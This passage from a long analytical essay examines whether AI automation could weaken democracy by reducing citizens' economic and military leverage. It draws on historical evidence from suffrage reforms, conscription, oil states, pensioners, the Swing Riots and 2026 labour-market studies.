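If automated police made revolution hopeless, the elite in this model would have no reason to offer money or the vote. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted, so it is better at explaining how people gain political rights than whether they keep them.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues report tests of the theory in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Between 1820 and 1938, a revolution somewhere in Europe raised the odds of a suffrage reform in neighbouring countries by 75%, which would raise a 3% chance in a given year to about 5%. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, riots that followed droughts raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This figure may overstate the riots'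 effect, because droughts can also weaken a government in other ways, such as by reducing its revenue. Aidt and colleagues also estimate that reformers would not have had a majority in Britain's 1831 parliament without the Swing Riots, a rural uprising in which labourers broke threshing machines.

The economist Roger Congleton objects that European reforms went through existing constitutional procedures, that many did not follow a large revolt, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* adds that states lacked the means to tax and redistribute on a large scale before they extended the vote. If so, elites could not have bought peace in the way the model describes. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially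 in extending the vote to women. Fear of revolution therefore seems to be one cause among several.

### Soldiers who become voters

In *Forged Through Fire*, Ferejohn and Rosenbluth (2017) argue that rulers also shared power to get people to fight. According to NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, they contrast the Middle Ages, when armoured cavalry needed few peasants and aristocrats conceded little, with the gunpowder era, when armies needed a great many peasants and aristocrats conceded much more. Ferejohn worries that professional armies and robots now "make ordinary people less important to defending the homeland".

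A government can conscript people but cannot easily force them to fight well. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) presents a model in which conscripts make an effort only if they expect to gain from it. The elite may promise them a share of national income, but if the conscripts would not trust that promise, the elite has to give them the vote.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link between conscription and male suffrage with records going back to the Napoleonic Wars. They looked at 1,371 country-years in which some men still could not vote, and found 47 extensions of male suffrage. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only while the country was at war. They found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms, and no sign that conscript armies protected democracies from coups. The men seem to have received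 the vote in exchange for risking their lives. If the elite had mainly feared armed men coming home, the effect should have been strongest just after a war and should have brought other democratic reforms too. With only 47 cases, a few unusual countries could have strongly influenced the result.

Many democracies have stopped conscripting their citizens. The United States ended its draft in 1973 without taking the vote away from anyone. This is good evidence that political rights can outlast the military need that helped to create them, although the American government still needed its citizens as workers and taxpayers.

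### When repression costs less than sharing

People can lose the vote if somebody powerful gains enough by taking it away. *A Theory of Political Transitions* points out that democracies tax the rich more heavily, which gives the rich a reason to oppose them. The political scientist Carles Boix argues that democracy is safer where incomes are fairly equal, because the majority then demands less redistribution. He also thinks the rich fear democracy less when they can move their capital abroad, because voters cannot tax it heavily.

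AI could affect Boix's two conditions in opposite ways. A collapse in the labour share would leave the owners of AI with far more to lose from taxes. But if they could easily move their profits abroad, they might tolerate elections because the winners could not tax them much. People would then keep the vote, but the governments they elected could not raise enough tax to pay for what voters needed.

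*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models how a state that represents the owners would respond to automation. In the model, automation raises the owners' share of income and makes workers more likely to revolt. The state can slow automation, share the gains or pay for repression. Sharing gets more expensive as automation proceeds, because it takes larger transfers to keep workers from revolting. Repression costs the same proportion of output however unequal incomes become. The state therefore eventually chooses repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. This result still holds when the model includes new kinds of work for people.

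In an extension of the model, owners live in a democracy that taxes them at the highest rate it can. If *s* is their share of income, *R* the cost of repression as a share of output and *χ* the chance that repression fails, a coup pays when the tax rate exceeds

1 − (1 − *χ*)(*s* − *R*)/*s*.

This version of the formula holds output and automation constant, which the full model does not. With repression costing 10% of output and failing 5% of the time, the results are:

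| Owners' share of income | Tax rate above which a coup pays |
|---|---|
| 40% | 28.8% |
| 60% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 15.6% |
| 100% | 14.5% |

As the owners' share rises, they have more to gain by escaping a given tax. AI could also make repression cheaper. If repression cost 2% of output, the owners would profit from a coup at any tax rate above 10% in every row.

Rich democracies have often taxed owners more heavily than this without provoking a coup. Owners compete with one another and rarely act as a group, and many of them value living under the law. They would also need soldiers and officials to cooperate. If a coup had a 50% chance of failing, the threshold in the 90% row would rise from 15.6% to about 56%. Forethought worries that machines could replace reluctant soldiers, which matters here because such machines could reduce *χ* as well as *R*.

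Governments have historically responded in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico's government repressed protests when miners feared losing their work to machines, while American authorities responded to coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate the miners. The Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer who had found a cheap way to move heavy columns, but refused to use the invention because he wanted to keep feeding the poor who did such work.

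### Oil money and democracy

Oil states offer the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government can fund itself without relying on its people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's oil exports, as a share of its output, with its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, earlier democracy, the size of the Muslim population and membership of the group of rich industrial countries.

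Ross estimates that a state that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s would lose 1.5 points because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and its income mostly goes to them rather than to the state.

Oil harmed democracy most in poor countries. Ross considers a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. Its democracy score would fall by about 0.93 points if income per head were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Ross saw no antidemocratic effect from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

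Ross considers three reasons why oil might have this effect. Governments may use the money to keep taxes low and buy support, they may spend it on police and soldiers, or the country may grow rich without the education and new occupations that usually help democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, so low taxes explain a small part of it at most.

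A ratio of oil exports to output can mislead, because it is high in any country that produces little else. Oil exports of $10 billion are 10% of a $100 billion economy but 50% of a $20 billion one. If bad government had kept the second economy small, oil would appear to have caused the bad government. Ross's results may have this problem, since the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

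The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons over a much longer period, using records going back to 1800, so they could observe many countries before those countries had oil. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely on oil. Some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the long record combines two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalised the industry and took the profits themselves. In Haber and Menaldo's data, oil was associated with less democracy after the nationalisations but not before. Earlier analyses had left out many authoritarian states because they often publish few statistics, but filling the gaps with statistical estimates gives the same pattern. A test using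 natural disasters elsewhere, which can raise the price of a country's oil regardless of its politics, also gives the same pattern.

The most plausible reading is that oil has held back democracy since the 1970s, mainly in countries where democracy was already weak and the government controlled the oil revenue. Even Ross's largest estimates of oil's effect are much smaller than the difference between a full democracy and a dictatorship.

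### Institutions that came before the money

Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the problem. When prospectors found oil there, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, working courts, an active press and little corruption. Its sovereign wealth fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

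Norway's government never stopped needing its people, however. Only about 30% of its revenue comes from oil, and Norwegians still work, pay most of the government's costs and serve in its army. The case shows that a good democracy can manage a windfall while its citizens have other leverage, but not what would happen if they had none.

Alaska gives its residents a more direct share. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. It also abolished its income tax, so its finances came to resemble those of a rentier state.

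In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year and ruled that legislators must approve the dividend annually, like other spending. The constitution protects the money in the fund, but residents aren't guaranteed a payment. Individually owned accounts, which Davidson proposes, might be harder to cut in a bad year. Alaskans could still vote the governor out, sue in an independent court or move to another state, whether or not they were useful to the oil industry.

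### Pensioners

Pensioners do little paid work and almost no fighting, yet politicians treat them with care. Under Britain's "triple lock", introduced in 2011, the state pension normally rises each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%. Successive governments kept it while cutting many other kinds of spending. In the 2020 American presidential election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24.

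Pensioners are the best evidence against the premise that governments heed only the people they need. But voting gives pensioners leverage. They also have a claim based on their past contributions, and they have support from relatives and future retirees that people living among Hanson's robots would lack.

If people still staffed the police and the army but machines did all other work, everyone else could live on government payments, as pensioners do now. Their political position might even be stronger than that of pensioners today, since almost all voters would want the payments to continue and a party that promised to cut them would need those voters' support.

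Automating the police and the army would remove the people who enforce election results, many of whom have parents who draw pensions. If the machines obeyed whoever held office, pensioners' votes would protect them only as long as the incumbent chose to respect the count. The votes could still protect them if the machines obeyed the courts and the lawful winner. The pensioners' case therefore suggests that people's political influence would depend less on whether they work and more on whom the armed machines obey.

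### Gulf citizens

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive generous benefits but have little say in government, so rulers with oil money do not always neglect their people. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the money.

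Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the danger each ruler faced. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a serious rebellion and spent heavily on services that could win people over. Aidt and colleagues note that governments that survived the Arab Spring hurriedly introduced reforms and benefits to calm the public. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that rulers who face a lasting threat will pay people rather than let them vote.

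A ruler with automated surveillance and weapons would have much less reason to fear a rebellion. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that such a regime could return to repression at any time. Other motives for treating citizens well might survive, including religious duty, family ties and a wish for prestige. A very rich ruler could also be generous at almost no personal cost. But citizens could not force the ruler, or the ruler's heirs, to stay generous. They still have some leverage today because they staff the ministries and the security forces, but full automation would remove that too.

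### How inequality could weaken democracy

People can also lose political voice without a coup. *AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy, and weaker democracy produces policies that increase inequality. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) explains that inequality gives the wealthy more influence, encourages corruption and populism, and makes the public more discontented. This makes it harder for a government to tax the rich or limit monopolies. Bell and Korinek fear that a sudden loss of many jobs could speed up the loop and leave society with lasting, great inequality and a weaker voice for ordinary people.

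The danger of the loop depends on how large each round of effects is relative to the last. If AI raises inequality by one unit and the political effects add half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, the total increase is two units. If each round is 90% as large as the last, the total is ten. If each round is at least as large as the last, inequality keeps rising until something else stops it. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI. The loop can also run the other way, so reforms that reduce inequality could help democracy, which would make further reforms easier.

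Bell and Korinek would therefore limit inequality by encouraging AI that assists workers, strengthening unions and stopping the tax system from favouring machines over employees. To protect democracy, they would make elections more secure and fair, fund campaigns publicly, restrict movement between government and industry jobs, and let citizens decide how to spend part of the public budget. Unions would lose their strength once employers no longer needed workers, but the political reforms could last longer. If jobs disappeared, Bell and Korinek would pay people an income without requiring them to work.

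Other political scientists share the concern about the wealthy. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that concentrated wealth and power could leave only the appearance of democracy. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's demand for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators.

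Voters might act before the loop had gone that far. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that people will be furious at being shut out of a booming economy and may stop the boom. That would show they still had power, but stopping AI would also mean giving up wealth they could have voted to share.

### How far oil is a guide to AI

The danger is in some respects greater than the example of oil states suggests. Oil states still need some people to extract the oil and run the government. They also sell the oil to economies that run on human labour, and they depend on other countries for weapons, machinery and often protection. Foreign governments can therefore press oil states to treat people better, although those governments often choose not to. If every major economy were automated, a state that neglected its people might have no customer or ally whose own government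 still answered to workers.

In other respects the comparison with oil is too pessimistic. The countries that lead in AI include long-established, rich democracies, where Ross found oil least harmful. Private companies own most of the AI industry, as foreign companies once owned most oil, so governments would not automatically receive the profits. They would have to pass taxes through elected legislatures, where citizens could demand a share.

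Under private ownership, a government that relied on a few companies for its revenue might listen to them instead of the voters. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* reports that corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in rich countries in 2022, and treats a shift towards the revenue pattern of oil states as a sign that the curse is taking hold. But the same shift would occur if a democracy taxed AI companies to support its citizens. Telling the two apart would require checking whether voters could still raise the tax against the companies' wishes.

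The historical evidence only partly supports the premise behind the intelligence curse. Need and fear helped people win political rights, but people have kept those rights after becoming less useful to their governments. No democracy has yet seen its people lose all of their usefulness at once. The argument for passing AI taxes early therefore also applies to legal control over automated forces, which would be easiest to secure while the government still depends on people who can refuse an unlawful order.

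## Whether lost work and status lead to unrest or social decline

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, nineteenth-century elites shared power because they feared revolt. People who lose their work to machines may revolt, but they may instead vote for parties that promise to overturn the existing order, or withdraw from public life. Withdrawal would put much less pressure on a government.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

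The Swing Riots in Britain are a well-studied case of violence against labour-saving machines. In more than 3,000 incidents, farm workers and craftsmen committed arson, looted, broke machines and attacked the authorities. Threshing, the work of separating grain from its husks, had supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. The riots helped reformers win a majority in the 1831 parliament.

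Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which could distort this comparison, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines because farmers grew less wheat there, and wheat was the only crop early machines could thresh at a profit. These parishes also had fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, although they had been no calmer in earlier decades.

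By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 additional riots, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 10. The central figure is too high to take literally, because 6.5 riots for each of the roughly 600 machines in the data would come to 3,900, and the data contain only about 3,000. The evidence that machines caused unrest is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

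Nearly three quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. If AI took over most kinds of work at once, displaced people would have no similar source of other work.

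### Robots and the radical right

Workers today can vote, which is a safer way to object. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studies voters in Western Europe from the late 1990s to 2016. It estimates each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that people with similar skills and backgrounds held in the region before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots.

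According to Bocconi University, where the researchers work, a voter at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation was 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than one at the 25th. This is a large difference given that average support was about 5%. In northern France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap reached 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and were less satisfied with democracy.

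In an earlier version of the research, Anelli and the same colleagues found that people exposed to automation felt less able to influence politics. Some people who feel this way may vote for a radical party and others may stop voting, so a rise in protest votes could understate how many people have lost faith in the political system.

Stanig told PsyPost that robots were only one cause among many, and suspects that the reaction took a right-wing form partly because labour unions had declined. If so, the politics of a backlash against AI will depend on which organisations are ready to lead it. Colantone is fairly hopeful about compensating people who lose out. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that adopt robots tend to thrive, so governments can tax and redistribute their profits.

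Votes for a radical party become a regime breakdown only if the party wins and then changes the rules so that it cannot lose.

### Too many graduates for the top positions

Popular anger rarely brings down a government by itself, according to Peter Turchin, a complexity scientist who builds mathematical models of history. In his theory, revolutions require both falling living standards among ordinary people and *elite overproduction*, which occurs when a society trains more people for high positions than it can place. Some of those who miss out become a "counter-elite" with the skills and connections to organise everyone else's discontent.

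AI could create the same surplus of candidates by removing elite positions. If 120 people train for 100 elite posts, 20 will be disappointed. If AI then eliminates 30 of those posts, that number rises to 50.

Turchin worries most about American law graduates. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates start on roughly $190,000 a year and about half on roughly $60,000, with almost nobody in between, and many owe $160,000 or more. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and he expects a severe shock to social stability over about a decade. He also notes that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers, but lawyers are common among ordinary politicians too, so their prominence in revolutions may show only that they tend to become leaders.

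Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, applies the theory to artificial general intelligence in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He reports that about 75% of past societies with both surplus elites and falling living standards suffered a civil war, revolution or other political collapse.

That percentage depends heavily on how researchers find their cases. Suppose 200 societies had these problems and 30 of them collapsed, a rate of 15%. If historians noticed the problems in all 30 but in only 10 of the societies that stayed peaceful, they would count 40 cases and calculate a rate of 75%. Historians study collapses more closely than quiet decades, so this error is a serious risk. The word "elite" is also loose enough that researchers can apply it to many cases after the event. A rise in the number of lawyers, for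 example, does not prove a surplus unless demand for legal work grew more slowly.

One reader of Turchin's essay also objected that its salary data were old, and Turchin replied that newer figures still show two separate groups. Another argued that the United States lacks both a large generation of angry young people and a revolutionary vision of a better future. Turchin agreed that the number of people in the most volatile age group is falling, but he does not consider age the main cause of instability. The objection about vision is harder to answer. Jack Goldstone, whose research Turchin's theory builds on, later wrote that his own work had understated the role of ideology in the early stages of revolutions. People facing hardship may only complain separately unless they share a belief that their rulers are unjust and that change is possible.

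Even if the theory is right, governments have few good remedies. Heath notes that creating state jobs for surplus graduates is expensive and may encourage more people to compete for elite status. China has restricted access to college and even high school, which has angered parents. Heath thinks free societies would be even less willing to accept such limits.

### Jobs in 2026

Call centres are among the clearest cases of shrinking employment. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. Before that, it had not fallen year on year since at least 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

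Call centres have given many people in poorer countries a way into formal office work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left call centres went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only about 11% reached growing fields such as technical support or software, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. The Philippines is a partial exception because its outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, but it needs more entry-level jobs, according to J.C. Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026).

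Beginners are also the main concern in the United States. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records up to June 2026 to examine the 19% employment gap mentioned earlier. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so some young people shut out of one job may have found another.

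Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment grew among experienced workers whose skills come from practice. But the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

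Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, are more doubtful that AI is responsible. They compared young workers with older ones, both in industries exposed to AI and in others, before and after each of three periods.

| Period | Relative change in young workers' employment in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −15% |
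| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −18% |
| Recent period, to the end of 2025 | −16% |

Young workers in these industries lost about as much ground in two recessions long before ChatGPT. Older workers in the same industries also lost jobs then, whereas this time their employment held up. Meng and Chen conclude that AI may have contributed but that these data cannot prove it. Studies of individual firms have also produced mixed results. One found slower hiring of junior staff at American firms that adopted AI, a Danish one found no such effect on people early in their careers, and another linked the use of an AI coding assistant with more hiring of junior software engineers.

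Reduced hiring is less likely than mass dismissal to cause a revolt. The threshers lost their winter wages in the same villages at the same time of year, and they knew which machine to blame. A graduate who gets no reply to a job application cannot tell whether AI was the reason, and has no workmates who lost the same job.

### Protest and violence in 2026

Opposition to AI grew in the United States in 2026, and a few people turned to threats or violence. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported an attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's house in April. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. San Francisco police also responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), published in September, described vandals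 who left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) found that local officials received threats over data centres and that police arrested residents at public meetings.

These incidents are serious but few, compared with the thousands of attacks in 1830. They are also poor evidence of what mass unemployment would do, because Wilkins connects the vandalism with fear of an AI doomsday, and the public meetings were about building data centres. Describing AI as inevitable may make violence more likely. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that people become desperate when they hear that AI will disrupt their lives and that nothing can stop it. If so, the language O'Sullivan criticises for serving AI companies could also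 endanger their staff.

### How human ability could decline

People who lose their place in the economy may not fight. Carvalho warns of an unlikely but extreme future in which human-level AI damages the social fabric and causes human productivity to collapse.

The collapse would start with decisions about what to learn. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode first performed about as well as the median entrant in programming contests, and its successor beat 85% of entrants. A student who sees this may decide not to learn programming. Carvalho argues that if enough students do the same, the program might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. Firms would then have more reason to use AI and less to train people, which resembles the "anticipatory disinvestment" that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

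A loss of skills through automation could spread to other skills and other people. Someone who leaves mathematics to a machine may become worse at the abstract thinking that mathematics develops. Senior scientists usually learn to judge research by first doing routine technical work, so automating that work could leave nobody able to supervise it. In a neighbourhood where most adults had lost their jobs, children would have fewer people around them to learn skills and habits such as punctuality from.

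Carvalho also expects rich and poor to lose touch with each other. A feudal lord was much richer than the peasants but still depended on a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith. A family with enough robots could make its own food, clothes and buildings. It would have little contact with anyone outside its class, and it would buy and sell so little that a government would have few transactions to tax.

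The closest precedent he names is the colonisation of indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children and attacked religious rituals, hunting and fishing, and local political institutions. Many communities could no longer sustain practices thousands of years old, and suffered addiction and other social problems. This shows that a society's abilities can collapse quickly. But colonial governments caused the collapse by force, while people facing AI would still be free to teach their children whatever they liked, so the precedent is better evidence about conquest than about competition with a more productive neighbour.

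The experience of Go players suggests that superior machines can discourage some people and spur others to improve. Lee Sedol, a champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, later retired, explaining that even the best human player could not defeat such an opponent. Other players studied the machines' moves and changed how people play, and in 2023 one of them beat a leading program by exploiting a weakness. But Go players had reasons to keep improving that did not depend on being the best, while many people learn accounting or programming only because somebody will pay them for it.

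### Income, status and purpose

Losing a job can harm people in several ways at once, so researchers find it hard to tell which matters most. The classic study is *Marienthal* (1933), in which Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel observed an Austrian village after its textile factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. Political clubs also lost members, and the villagers became passive rather than rebellious. But most families were living on small benefits that would run out, so poverty may explain much of their apathy.

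*Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, separates the effect of status on life satisfaction from the effects of income and work. It uses German survey data on people who went straight from unemployment to retirement. They became markedly more satisfied with their lives, even though they still had no job and their incomes did not rise, probably because society expects unemployed people to work but does not expect pensioners to. People who retired from a job showed little change in satisfaction on average.

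This is encouraging evidence about a world without work, because the shame of unemployment might disappear if nobody had to work. However, pensioners have already had a working life, which often helped them build a family and an identity. A 20-year-old who had never been needed might feel differently.

Workers' bargaining power may also matter. In the United States, the real wages of men without college degrees have stagnated since the late 1970s, and more recently their life expectancy has fallen. Turchin argues that technology was partly to blame, but that workers' loss of bargaining power did more to hold down their pay. Some of these men left the labour force and many voted for politicians who attacked the existing system, but most did not revolt.

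### Whether comfort would calm politics

A rich automated society might avoid both unrest and decline. John Maynard Keynes imagined in 1930 that his generation's grandchildren would hardly need to work. Erik Brynjolfsson has described a "Digital Athens", in which machines do the work that slaves did in ancient Athens, leaving everyone free for art, politics and learning.

The evidence partly supports this hope. Threshing machines caused less unrest where labourers had other ways to earn a living, so a secure income would probably have prevented many of the riots. The experience of the German pensioners suggests that people can be content without jobs if others respect them.

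A high income would do less to satisfy people who want rank. If everyone became ten times richer, a parliament would still have the same number of seats, and a disappointed law graduate would be no closer to winning one. Turchin's counter-elites could therefore persist without poverty. Political violence can also begin without famine, as the American Civil War did.

Carvalho objects that the hopeful picture assumes democratic institutions will survive. Athenian citizens shared in their city's wealth because they ruled it, but people who had lost their leverage would depend on the machines' owners to keep paying for their leisure.

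Free time could also increase or reduce political activity. People without jobs would have more time to protest, as Duvenaud points out. Or they might spend it on entertainment that AI made for them personally. Carvalho expects virtual worlds to become so much more attractive than ordinary life that many people will choose them and stop paying attention to politics.

### Quiet without consent

Some groups stay quiet because they have no power to do anything else. Turchin gives the extreme example of American horses, which could not resist as engines replaced them and their number fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960. People are far more able to resist, but a government can reduce that ability. In England, army units put down the Swing Riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, so the peace that followed did not mean that labourers had accepted the machines.

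Kulveit and colleagues expect that automated policing could suppress unrest before a riot starts. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it. China also exports the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies.

An absence of protest is weaker evidence that people are content when the government is better at preventing protest. Suppose an observer thinks a population is equally likely to be content or discontented, and that a content population stays quiet in 90% of years and a discontented one in 30%. After a quiet year, the chance that people are content is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If automated policing keeps a discontented population quiet in 85% of years, that chance falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.85), or about 51%, barely above the observer's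 initial estimate of 50%.

Visible participation could also become hard to interpret. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that officials have treated a flood of well-argued letters as a sign that many people care about an issue, because the letters took effort to write. People can use AI to write a million of them with almost no effort, even if every sender is a real citizen. Officials might then ignore sincere complaints along with the rest. Secret ballots would be better evidence of consent, if voters had a real choice and the losing side left office.
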